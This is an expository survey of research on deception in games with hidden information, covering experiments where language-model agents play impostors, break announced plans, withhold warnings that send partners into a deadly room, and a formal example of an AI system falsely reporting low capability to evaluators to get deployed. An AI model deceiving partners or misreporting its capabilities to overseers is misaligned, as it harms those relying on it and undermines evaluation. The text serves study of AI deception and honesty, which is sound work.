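The later paper *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) separates uncertainty about which types will be drawn from uncertainty about the distribution they are drawn from. A principal who knows that one partner in ten is an impostor faces only the first kind, while one who has met just a few partners faces both. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends risk aversion to stochastic games with imperfectly rational players, and covers uncertainty about the environment and the other players'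 policies. It uses the standard result that many risk measures can be written as worst-case averages over altered probabilities. In the example above, the cautious principal acts as if impostors were four times as common as they are.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) addresses the risk of a wrong prior more directly. In its capture-the-flag games, a Blue team searches for a flag whose location only the Red team knows. If Blue plans for a 60% chance that the flag is on the right, it may do badly when Red mostly hides it on the left. Blue's regret is how much less it earns than it could have earned if it had known the flag's location. One cautious approach is to minimise the largest regret over all locations. In the high-stakes delegation round, a principal who minimises its largest regret delegates with probability 1/6 and has a regret of 8.3 against either type. A principal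 who trusts a prior of one impostor in ten always delegates, and one who maximises its worst-case payoff never does.

Counting every type equally can be too cautious if some are very unlikely. Aggarwal and How therefore minimise the largest regret over a set of types that together have a high probability under the prior. In their experiments, the resulting policies did substantially better in the worst case than Bayesian Nash policies. The policy depends on how much probability the set must cover. If 90% is enough, a principal facing one impostor in ten can leave impostors out of the set and delegate every time.

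## Do language-model agents deceive in games with hidden information?

A language model can play these games in ordinary language by reading the rules in a prompt, then writing messages and choosing actions. Nobody programs its policy, so only experiments can show whether it plays anything like an equilibrium. Three studies each hid different information from the players. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, made some players impostors in the computer game Among Us. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, hid only what each player planned to do. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, gave one player knowledge that the others needed.

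| | Milkowski and Weninger | Shi and colleagues | Casey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Who is an impostor | What each player plans to do | Which of four rooms is deadly |
| Where it comes from | The prompt assigns the role | The model makes the plan | The prompt supplies the knowledge, and the model decides how to use it |
| Amount of play | 1,100 games | 2,520 trials of ten rounds | 392 runs in the main condition |
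| What counts as deception | Vague, false or incomplete statements | Acting differently from one's announcement | Luring others to the deadly room, lying, or failing to warn |

### Impostors by assignment

In Milkowski and Weninger's text version of Among Us, crew members carry out tasks while impostors try to kill them unseen. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, every survivor speaks three times and then votes. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns whether that player was an impostor. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crew members. Milkowski and Weninger ran 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, an older model, played every role.

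This is a hidden-role game like Avalon. The type is the role, which chance assigns once and the prompt reveals only to its holder. Nobody has calculated an equilibrium for the whole game, but a single vote is easy to solve. Suppose three players remain, one is an impostor, nobody has evidence, and the crew will lose unless it ejects the impostor now. If the impostor speaks and votes exactly as a crew member would, the crew can succeed at most one time in three. The crew can guarantee a one-in-three chance with a fixed rule, such as always voting for the first player on the list. The impostor's best policy is therefore to pool with the crew.

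The agents' speech came close to pooling. Proposals about what to do next made up 99.3% of the crew's utterances and 98.1% of the impostors', while statements of fact, such as denials and alibis, made up 0.5% and 1.7%. Suppose a crew member in a four-player game gives each of the others probability 1/3 of being the impostor and judges them only by the form of their sentences. One of the rare statements of fact would raise the speaker's probability to 0.63, but a proposal would barely change it.

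Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to classify deceptive speech, and it agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 utterances. Of the utterances it labelled, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. They conclude that the agents prefer ambiguity to lying. But equivocation also dominated the labels for crew members, who had no role to hide, so the label may partly reflect how vaguely Llama 3.2 talks. The percentages also cover only the kinds of deception, not how often impostors deceived anyone.

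Impostors won more often than crews, but the amount and type of deceptive speech did not reliably predict who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion, though those games may simply have had more meetings and therefore more talk. Crews that ejected more players won more often, while longer or more frequent discussions made little difference. Without knowing how often votes went to an impostor, we can't tell whether impostors won because they deceived well or because crews detected them poorly.

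Even clear lies would have been weak evidence that the model is disposed to deceive, because the prompt told each impostor its role and that it had to avoid detection to win. An experiment like this can show whether a model is able to deceive when its role calls for it, but not whether it would do so otherwise.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

Shi and colleagues assigned no deceptive roles. In each round, five agents privately wrote a plan, announced their intended actions in turn, and then secretly chose what to do. Afterwards they saw everyone's choices and payoffs and rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. All five agents used the same model in 18 conditions, and the other 108 mixed two models.

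Every agent knows all the payoffs, so none has a private type in Harsanyi's sense. Each agent's policy is hidden, and a hidden policy is closer to Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's idea of a type as a program. The policy comes from the language model, and the agents' announcements are cheap talk.

One of the six games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others order. In the one-round equilibrium everyone orders the expensive dish and earns 2, although everyone would earn 3 if they all ordered the cheap one. The prompts did not include the number of rounds, so everyone ordering the cheap dish could also be an equilibrium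 if the agents thought the probability of another round was about 0.79 or more.

The one-round equilibrium determines what the diners order but not whether they tell the truth, since no announcement should change a selfish diner's order. GPT agents ordered the expensive dish in every round and broke 96.7% of their announcements. Claude agents also ordered it nearly always, but they broke their announcements less often after the first round: 100% in the first, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Both groups averaged 2.00 per round.

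Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the opposite direction from GPT, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99. The scoring rule treats this the same as GPT's behaviour, even though each broken announcement left the other diners better off.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude agents broke 61.9% of their announcements in a game where each wanted someone else to volunteer, but none in a game that paid everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. In the effort game, everyone does best in the equilibrium where all agents choose maximum effort, so an agent gains by announcing maximum effort truthfully. Claude groups announced and chose maximum effort in every round, and earned the maximum payoff of 5.

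Shi and colleagues also compared broken announcements with the agents' private plans. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of them were already in the plan. The plans are only what the agents wrote, and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

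Llama agents' play in the El Farol bar game was far from any equilibrium. Going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half of the five agents go and −5 otherwise, and staying home pays 0. In the simplest equilibria, exactly two go. Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed home, and only one of their 1,000 decisions was to go. When all five stayed home, any one of them could have earned 10 by going. They rated one another's trustworthiness at 1.14 on average, where 1 meant "will definitely defect/lie", but they behaved as if the announcements were true.

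Something similar happened in the volunteering game. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. If somebody does, volunteers earn 0 and the others earn 1. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents promised to volunteer and none did. An agent that believes even one other agent's promise does best to break its own, so if everyone believes the promises, everyone can end up losing 5.

In mixed groups, an agent's payoff depended heavily on its partners. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as cheap talk. This can't be the whole explanation, because two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than their partners. The paper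 also describes the payoff gaps in the bar game as below 0.40, but its results include a gap of 8.51. A lone Claude agent earned 8.55 per round in that game, evidently by going to the bar while four Llama agents stayed home.

### Keeping quiet about a deadly room

In Four Bridges, three rooms contain food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the death room, loses 1 point. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two agents sharing one earn 1 each, and three or more earn 0. Four agents talk for 35 seconds and then vote for their rooms, and each vote is final and public. One agent, the informed agent, receives a private message naming the death room. The others don't know that anyone has this information.

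The informed agent's type is its knowledge of which room is deadly. The prompt supplies that knowledge and instructs every agent to maximise its score, but it does not instruct anyone to deceive. Casey and colleagues did not compute an equilibrium, but the payoffs allow a simple one in which everyone ignores messages about the death room and each agent takes a different room, with the informed agent in a food room. The informed agent earns 2, the most anyone can earn, so it has no reason to move. An uninformed agent that thinks nobody knows the death room expects 1.25 from a room of its own and 0.5 from sharing one, so it has no reason to move either.

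A warning would benefit the group. Without one, the four agents earn 2, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 5. If everyone avoids the death room, two agents have to share, and the total rises to 6. But if the informed agent is as likely to share as anyone else, its expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, so a selfish agent would not warn the others.

Eight recent models each played the informed agent 49 times, always with three different models as partners. The outcomes were close to this equilibrium. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and at least one other agent entered the death room in 94%. Both figures would be 100% in the equilibrium.

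The models reached these outcomes in different ways. Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of all runs, with the following rates for each model.

| Informed model | Deceptive runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 | 100% each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% |

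Fable and Opus usually proposed that another agent take the death room. Grok more often stayed silent or agreed to a plan that put someone there. Terra named the death room in 78% of its runs. The eight models differed so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them, and behavior varied widely even among Anthropic's models and among OpenAI's.

The rates also depend on the definition of deception. Three language models labelled each message without knowing who sent it or which room was deadly, and fixed rules then classified each run using the labels and the agents' actions. In a sample of 24 runs, human annotators agreed with the classifications 85% of the time on average. The rules count silence as deception if it leaves others without information they need. Only 4 of the 392 runs were classified as false statements about the rooms or the agent's knowledge, or as false offers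 to take the death room, although a run classified as luring could also contain a lie.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge that dishonesty is a rational strategy here and that a model may take the consequences less seriously in a game than in real use. In one variation, they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. This did not change the informed agent's own payoffs, so the equilibrium stayed the same. Only Opus changed its behaviour substantially, and it still deceived in 76% of runs.

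In another variation, all the agents were told that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which agent it was. The original game has no common prior, since the uninformed agents have no reason to consider that anyone might be informed. The added sentence makes it common knowledge that one agent is informed. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus, but remained high for Fable and Grok.

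The equilibrium in which everyone ignores warnings still exists in this variation, so payoffs alone don't explain the change. Casey and colleagues suspect that the change came from other agents asking who was informed. Once asked, an informed agent can no longer just omit what it knows, and must answer truthfully, lie or conspicuously avoid the question. Runs classified as false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the agent denied having the information.

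### Doubting a true warning

Honest agents often failed to save the others. In the original game, 237 uninformed agents received a warning from an informed agent that behaved honestly. About half of them openly doubted the warning, for example by challenging it or asking for reasons. Of these doubters, 44% entered the death room, as did 21% of the rest, so about one in three of all the warned agents entered it. The same share would have done so if they had all ignored the warnings and the four agents had taken one room each.

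Ignoring a warning can be rational, but only for an agent that strongly doubts it. Suppose an agent has claimed a room for itself and hears that the room is deadly. It believes there is a probability p that the speaker knows, and that otherwise the speaker is guessing. Staying is worth 1.25 − 2.25p and moving in with one other agent is worth 0.5 + 0.5p, so the agent should move if p is above 3/11, or about 27%.

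A low p was defensible in the original game. The prompt told uninformed agents that they could not identify the death room by looking, and it did not mention that anyone might know which room it was. A selfish speaker could also have invented a warning to keep a food room for itself. In that game, an uninformed agent entered the death room in 88% of honest runs. When everyone knew that one agent was informed, this happened in only 1 of 229 honest runs.

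An agent that already wanted a room had a reason to dispute a warning about it, so doubt may not have caused the deaths. Casey and colleagues checked one version of this explanation. Only 15 of the 237 agents had already been assigned the death room when the first warning arrived, and 20% of them doubted it, compared with 54% of the others. The models also differed. Opus voiced doubt in 84% of cases. Grok entered the death room 92% of the time when it had voiced doubt and 39% of the time when it had not.

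The wording of a warning may also affect whether partners believe it. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was the informed agent, with three copies of Gemma 4 31B as partners, and it deceived them in 86% of runs. Casey and colleagues tried two ways to make it more honest. Steering, which shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced deception to 0% at its strongest setting. Additional training reduced it to 6%. The trained model gave short warnings, which 37% of its partners doubted, and someone entered the death room in 22% of runs. Only 4% of partners doubted the steered model's longer warnings, and nobody entered the room.

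The informed agent did worse when it was honest, as one would expect from the payoffs. It had a food room to itself in 80% of the original Qwen runs, but in only 27% with the strongest steering and 37% after training. Part of the difference may come from Gemma's faster responses, which let it claim a room before Qwen did.

### Solving for the best message

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to have a model calculate an equilibrium for messages in ordinary language, which none of the experiments above did. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to report, like the prosecutor and the employment agency described earlier.

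Another standard example is a professor who writes recommendation letters. One student in three is strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and earns 0 by hiring nobody. The professor gains 1 for every student hired. If the professor recommends everyone, the letters carry no information and the employer hires nobody, because the expected payoff from hiring a student is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If the professor recommends only strong students, the employer hires all of them, or one-third of all students.

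The professor does best by recommending every strong student and a fraction x of the weak ones. The employer will follow a recommendation as long as

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × x ≥ 0, so x ≤ 1/2.

This is called an obedience constraint. At x = 1/2, the professor recommends two-thirds of the students. Half of those recommended are strong, so the employer is just willing to hire anyone recommended. The professor has doubled the number of students hired, while the employer earns 0 on average, as it would by hiring nobody. The employer knows the professor's rule, so it isn't fooled.

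Li and colleagues replace "strong" and "weak" with written descriptions of students, and "recommend" with a full letter. Language models play both roles, and each policy is a choice of prompt.

1. Start with one prompt for the sender and one for the receiver, and estimate the payoffs by having the models play.
2. Solve the small game in which each side chooses among its existing prompts.
3. Ask a language model to write a better prompt for each side against the other side's current policy.
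4. Add any new prompts and repeat until no new ones appear.

The receiver's prompt represents the sender's commitment by including the parts of the sender's prompt that determine how the sender writes. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduces known results in the classic problems and finds effective strategies with free-form text and repeated rounds. They also say it converges to an approximate equilibrium, but in practice the search stops when the language model finds no new prompt, and a better one may still exist.

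Li and colleagues found that models with standard safety training were poor persuaders at first and struggled to hide or blur relevant facts, which slowed the search. They therefore had another model score how well each letter obscured the truth, and the sender revised its letter in response. This step partly accounts for any skill at concealment in the final letters, so that skill is not evidence that the models would conceal information unprompted.

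## What can these models not say about a deceptive agent?

The experiments with language models each counted something different as deception, from not doing what was announced to staying silent. More precise definitions exist, but they differ on whether an impostor is deceptive if it never makes a false statement and the principal expects to meet an impostor in a known share of its games.

### Lying, deceiving and bluffing

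Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie by its content. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. Whether a message is deceptive depends instead on the receiver. Let µ(· | m) be the receiver's belief after message m, and let θ be the true state. Then m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n such that

µ(· | m) = p · µ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

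where p is at least 0 and below 1, µ(θ | n) is positive, and ρ is a belief that gives the truth probability 0. In other words, the belief after m is the belief after n with some falsehood mixed in. With only two types, this means that the receiver gives the true type a lower probability after m than after n. A bluff is a deception meant to benefit the sender. Actions can deceive as well as words.

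If every partner announces that it is an ally and the principal ignores the announcement, an impostor that makes it is lying but deceives nobody, because no announcement would have changed the principal's belief. A patient impostor deceives without lying when it completes a low-stakes task. If one partner in ten is an impostor, completing the task leaves the principal's suspicion at 0.1, whereas sabotage would raise it to 1. Completing it is also a bluff, because the impostor does so to get the final task. Sobel shows that there is no deception in an equilibrium where every type acts differently, or in a pooling equilibrium where the receiver would believe the same thing after any message.

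A stricter definition of deception would require beliefs that don't follow from Bayes' rule and the sender's real policy. As Sobel notes, deception would then be impossible in equilibrium. For example, if three in ten partners are impostors, a completed task in the last low-stakes round lowers the principal's suspicion to 1/6. The principal is wrong about some of the partners that complete the task, but its suspicion is accurate for the group, because exactly one in six of them is an impostor.

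An impostor can't lower the principal's suspicion on average. Its mixture of compliance and sabotage in that round raises the principal's belief that it is an impostor from 0.3 to an average of 0.61. In general, if a receiver knows the prior and the sender's policy and applies Bayes' rule, the average probability the receiver assigns to the sender's true type never falls below the prior.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same puzzle with a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. The puzzle is whether the signal is still deceptive once the prey have adapted and it no longer favours "mate" over "predator". Under Sobel's definition, it is still deceptive if the predator could have done something else that would have made the prey more suspicious.

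Real people can be fooled more systematically. Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* assumes that players have correct but only coarse knowledge of one another's strategies. Suppose three partners in ten are patient impostors, there are ten low-stakes rounds before the final task, and the principal always delegates. Partners then sabotage 0.3/11, or 2.7%, of all tasks. A principal who knows only this overall rate expects a payoff of 8.4 from delegating the final task, but the true expected payoff is −8.

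Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, found similar behaviour in the laboratory. Roughly 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until a key period and then lied, and this tactic earned more than their other tactics. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie showed no caution in the key period. Sequential equilibrium does not predict these results, but a model in which three-quarters of the subjects reason coarsely fits them.

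### Deception in a structural causal game

A structural causal game is a game drawn as a graph without cycles. Its nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs, and its arrows show what each of them depends on, including what each player sees before deciding. An analyst can fix a variable or cut an arrow and work out how the players would respond. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use such graphs to apply a definition that Ward and other co-authors had developed. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if:

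- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe it.

The paper defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour. T believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. S intends to cause an outcome if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed.

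In the War game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, and a separate 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, both types defend, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating.

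The strict equilibrium account and the causal account differ on whether this game involves deception. After seeing the signaller defend, the target gives it a 0.9 probability of being strong, which is correct, so on the strict account nobody is deceived. On the causal account, a weak signaller deceives the target, because the target acts as if it had seen a strong signaller and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The weak signaller defends in order to prevent that attack, since it would retreat if the target were certain not to attack. Sobel's definition also counts this as deception, because a retreat would have made the target think the signaller was more likely to be weak.

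Defining an agent's beliefs by its actions is a problem because actions also depend on the stakes. When one partner in five is an impostor, the principal works alone in the high-stakes round. It would do the same if it had observed that its partner was an impostor, and it would delegate if it had observed an ally. By this definition, the principal believes its partner is an impostor, even though it gives that a probability of only 0.2. This belief is false in four games out of five, but nobody has deceived the principal, because no ally intends it to hold the belief.

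Sahbane and colleagues also tested two remedies suggested by the graph. One cuts the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's during training, so that the signaller can't learn to influence the target. The other, called shielding, checks each improved policy for deception and accepts it only if it passes. In the War game, both methods led to the honest policy, which lowers the signaller's average payoff from 2.9 to 2.8.

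In another game, the signaller reports a number that the target has to guess, and the signaller's reward depends only on that guess. One time in ten, the signaller would gain more from a wrong guess. Cutting the arrow left it unable to learn anything, including how to help, while with shielding it found the best honest policy. These games have one move per player and a target whose policy never changes. The shield also has to check every possible setting, which may be impractical in larger games.

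### Where the prior comes from

The strict account requires the principal to know the true share of impostors. If it has never met one, it might estimate their share from other principals' records of the high-stakes round. Suppose those records cover n partners, all allies. If the principal started by considering every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the next partner a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being an impostor, and the principal delegates once the records show five allies. If it started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on shares near 0 and 1, the probability is 1/(2n + 2), and three allies are enough. The principal can't tell from the records which starting point is right. Both calculations also assume that the next partner comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

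A designer could instead base the prior on the mixture of partners in training, or give more weight to types with shorter descriptions, as Meulemans and colleagues do. The training mixture reflects the designer's choices, and a description's length depends on the language it is written in. None of these methods explains why the partner should start from the same prior.

### When players are wrong about each other

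Different priors can change play even if the principal's belief is correct. Suppose that in the delegation game with one low-stakes round, one partner in ten is an impostor, but the impostor wrongly thinks it is common knowledge that three in ten are. It then plays the equilibrium for a prior of 0.3 and sabotages the low-stakes task with probability 8/15, for a payoff of 2. If it had completed the task, the principal would have delegated the final one for certain, and the impostor would have earned 21. The principal averages 7.56, compared with 5 if impostors knew its real belief.

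Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, developed a notation for such cases. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs like the one above. In their version, each player assigns probabilities to "subjective" diagrams, each of which specifies a game and what every player in it believes. Following the beliefs from one diagram to the next gives a belief hierarchy, and the players don't need a common prior.

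Their example is an evaluation of an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports a capability level, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system earns 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The two players have different games in mind:

| | The real game, which the human knows | The game the system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The true capability and the report | Only the report |
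| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff from not deploying | 0 | 0 |

The human also knows what the system believes, while the system thinks its own version of the game is common knowledge. In the real game, the human deploys the system if its report is true, so the system would get 1 every time by reporting honestly. But the system believes that the human is looking for dangerous capabilities, so it always reports low. When its capability is high, the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy it. The system averages 0.8 instead of the 1 it expected, and the human averages 0.9 instead of 1. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game.

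No common prior fits these beliefs. The system is certain of the situation it imagines, I, both in I and in the real situation, R. Bayes' rule can produce that certainty from a common prior only if the prior gives R probability 0. But then the human, starting from the same prior, could not be certain of R. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that such inconsistency is normal, because consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible arrangements of beliefs.

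A Nash equilibrium defined over both situations still exists, but it predicts very little. It allows the human to act at random in the imagined game, because the real human gives that game probability 0 and loses nothing by acting randomly in it. But the system thinks it is facing a rational human in that game and has no reason to expect random choices.

Foxabbott and colleagues therefore cut off the hierarchy and solve it from the bottom, much as in an interactive POMDP. They assume the system believes that the human expects honest reports. The system then expects the human to deploy it after a report of "low" and refuse after "high", so it always reports "low". The real human anticipates this, checks the system's true capability and deploys it only if the report is true.

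The answer can depend on the assumption the reasoning starts from. If three systems in ten had high capability and the imagined human expected every system to report low, deploying after "low" would be worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, and the imagined human would refuse to deploy. An analyst therefore has to know both that the system is mistaken and what it thinks the evaluator expects.

### Aims that change, or that no payoff function captures

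Most models in this literature give each player one type for the whole game, but further training can change what an agent aims for. Models in which types change with known probabilities can represent some of these changes. Suppose a partner is certain to start as an ally, but before each later round an ally has a 2% chance of permanently becoming an impostor. If impostors complete every low-stakes task, the principal's suspicion rises on its own, to 0.166 after nine such chances and 0.183 after ten. The principal would delegate the high-stakes task after nine but not after ten. In the extreme case where the type is redrawn every round, past behaviour is no guide at all. In Vasal and colleagues' model, the probabilities of change can also depend on the players' actions.

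Changing types make it unclear what a player is trying to maximise. The usual formula counts each round's payoff according to the player's type in that round. Consider an ally that has an even chance of becoming an impostor just before the final round, when the principal will delegate. Under the formula, the final round is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15, because sabotage is worth 20 to an impostor. But sabotage is worth −50 according to the ally's present aims, so the final round is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 50 = −20, and the ally would prefer the principal to work alone. A modeller can avoid this problem by treating the present and future versions as separate players. Sobel models self-deception in the same way, treating the receiver as a later version of the sender. But the modeller still has to supply the list of possible aims and the chance of moving from one to another, and for a learning agent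 both may depend on its whole training history.

An agent may also have no stable aim. Any policy is optimal under some payoff function, such as one that assigns 1 to each action the policy would take and 0 to any other. Finding a payoff function that fits an agent's behavior is therefore no evidence that the agent has an aim, and we can't use a function like this to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

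Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's types avoid the problem because they are programs, which need not maximise anything. But suppose two partners, one a patient impostor and the other lacking the skill for high-stakes work, both complete every low-stakes task and ruin the final one. They are identical as programs, and no record of the game distinguishes them. Only the impostor deceives on the causal definition, because it would sabotage earlier if it were guaranteed the final task. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the incentives and see whether the partner's policy changes.

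### Deceiving because of a wrong estimate of the risk

So far, deception has come from payoffs that the deceiver hides. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study an agent with no hidden payoff that deceives because it underestimates its chance of being caught. It earns V_H for acting honestly, V_S for deceiving successfully and V_F if caught, where V_S > V_H > V_F. The true chance of being caught is p, but the agent can only entertain values in a fixed range. It does best by its own estimate to deceive if that estimate is below

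(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

With the paper's payoffs of 100 for success, 10 for honesty and −100 for being caught, the threshold is 90/200 = 0.45.

The paper uses Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief over the models that, among those the agent can represent, best fit the results of that action. The best-fitting models have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(true probability / model's probability) over the true distribution of outcomes. Nash equilibrium requires the agent to predict the results of its action correctly, while Berk-Nash equilibrium only requires the best predictions it can represent. A wider concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, covers any set of actions in which each action is optimal under some belief over the models that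 best fit data from some mixture of actions in the set, so it allows behaviour that never converges.

If the true chance of being caught is above the threshold, three regimes are possible:

| Regime | Range of estimates in the experiment | Equilibrium | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: the whole range is below the threshold | 0 to 0.1 | Deception | Deception |
| Conflicted: the range includes the threshold | 0.1 to 0.6 | Honesty | Both |
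| Pessimistic: the whole range is above the threshold | 0.9 to 1 | Honesty | Honesty |

Suppose deception is caught 80% of the time. The overconfident agent raises its estimate of this risk as far as it can, to 0.1, and still expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from deceiving, although it actually averages −60. The conflicted agent, if it deceives, raises its estimate to 0.6, expects −20 and turns honest. But honest actions produce no evidence about the risk, so data from them alone still fit estimates as low as 0.1, and an agent with such an estimate would deceive. The pessimistic agent never deceives, even when deception would be safe.

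Xu and colleagues tested this with six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They used system prompts to give each model one of the three ranges and varied the true risk from 0 to 1. Overconfident models deceived nearly 100% of the time even when they were almost certain to be caught, and pessimistic models almost never deceived even at zero risk. Conflicted models deceived less as the risk rose, but often kept deceiving when it was above 0.45.

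These results show that prompted beliefs can outweigh feedback in context. They don't show that language models have such restricted beliefs unprompted, or that ordinary training would produce them. The conflicted case is also a weak test, because the theory allows both actions there. Each model had only its ten most recent results in context, so evidence that it had been caught could drop out. A Bayesian agent that remembered everything and started with some weight on every estimate in its range would eventually stop deceiving in the conflicted case.

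The formula for the threshold includes the penalty, although the paper's summary also claims that strategic deception depends on the agent's range of beliefs rather than on the size of penalties. If the penalty for being caught were more than 800 instead of 100, the threshold would fall below 0.1, and deception would no longer be an equilibrium even for the overconfident agent.

Another part of the paper models simpler deception as a mistake about rewards. The agent assumes that if a false but plausible answer earns approval with probability θ, an honest one earns it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for false answers and 0.8 for honest ones. An agent that starts by giving false answers sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and never switches. If both probabilities are below 0.5, whichever kind of answer it gives looks worse than the other,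 so it keeps switching. In a related experiment on agreeing with users' mistakes, the six models were reliably honest only when honesty earned approval more than half the time and agreement earned it less than half the time. They switched most often when both probabilities were low.

Neither model has a second player who could hold a false belief, so neither can explain how an agent misleads anyone or how a wary principal would respond. They can explain why an agent keeps choosing an action labelled "deceptive". In the delegation game, an impostor's chance of being caught depends on the principal's policy, which may change as the principal learns.

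### Stating the assumptions

A defender of Bayesian games can reply that they make the assumptions behind a safety claim explicit. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) ask when two robots will be corrigible, meaning that they let a person correct them. Each robot can choose action α or β, or defer to a human who chooses for it. In one example, the robots always receive the same payoff as each other but don't know which of two payoff tables applies. The highest payoff is 4, which they receive in one table if the first robot chooses α and the second chooses β, and in the other table if the first chooses β and the second chooses α. The human picks the best available outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

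With the payoffs in that example, if the robots consider both tables equally likely, both defer when p is above 2/3 and neither does when p is below it. If they are 90% sure of the first table, both defer only when p is above about 0.95. Whether the robots accept correction therefore depends on how sure they are of the task and how much they trust the human's judgement, and a critic can challenge either number. When the robots' interests may conflict, Dable-Heath and colleagues also find surprising cases in which a robot defers more as the human becomes less rational.

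If nobody can defend a prior, worst-case analysis can replace it at a cost in performance. The high-stakes delegation round shows how large the cost can be:

| Principal's rule | Average payoff with one impostor in ten | Average payoff with three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a prior of one in ten: always delegate | 4 | −8 |
| Minimise the largest regret: delegate with probability 1/6 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
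| Maximise the worst-case payoff: never delegate | 0 | 0 |

A belief-free equilibrium, which Foxabbott and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work, is another way to do without a prior. Its policies don't depend on what the players believe about the state of nature, but one may not exist. In the high-stakes round, if allies comply and impostors sabotage, no choice by the principal is best against both.

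Worst-case analysis still needs a list of what the partner might do and how much harm each action could cause. If the principal could lose 500 from sabotage instead of 50, minimising the largest regret would mean delegating one time in 51 instead of one in six.
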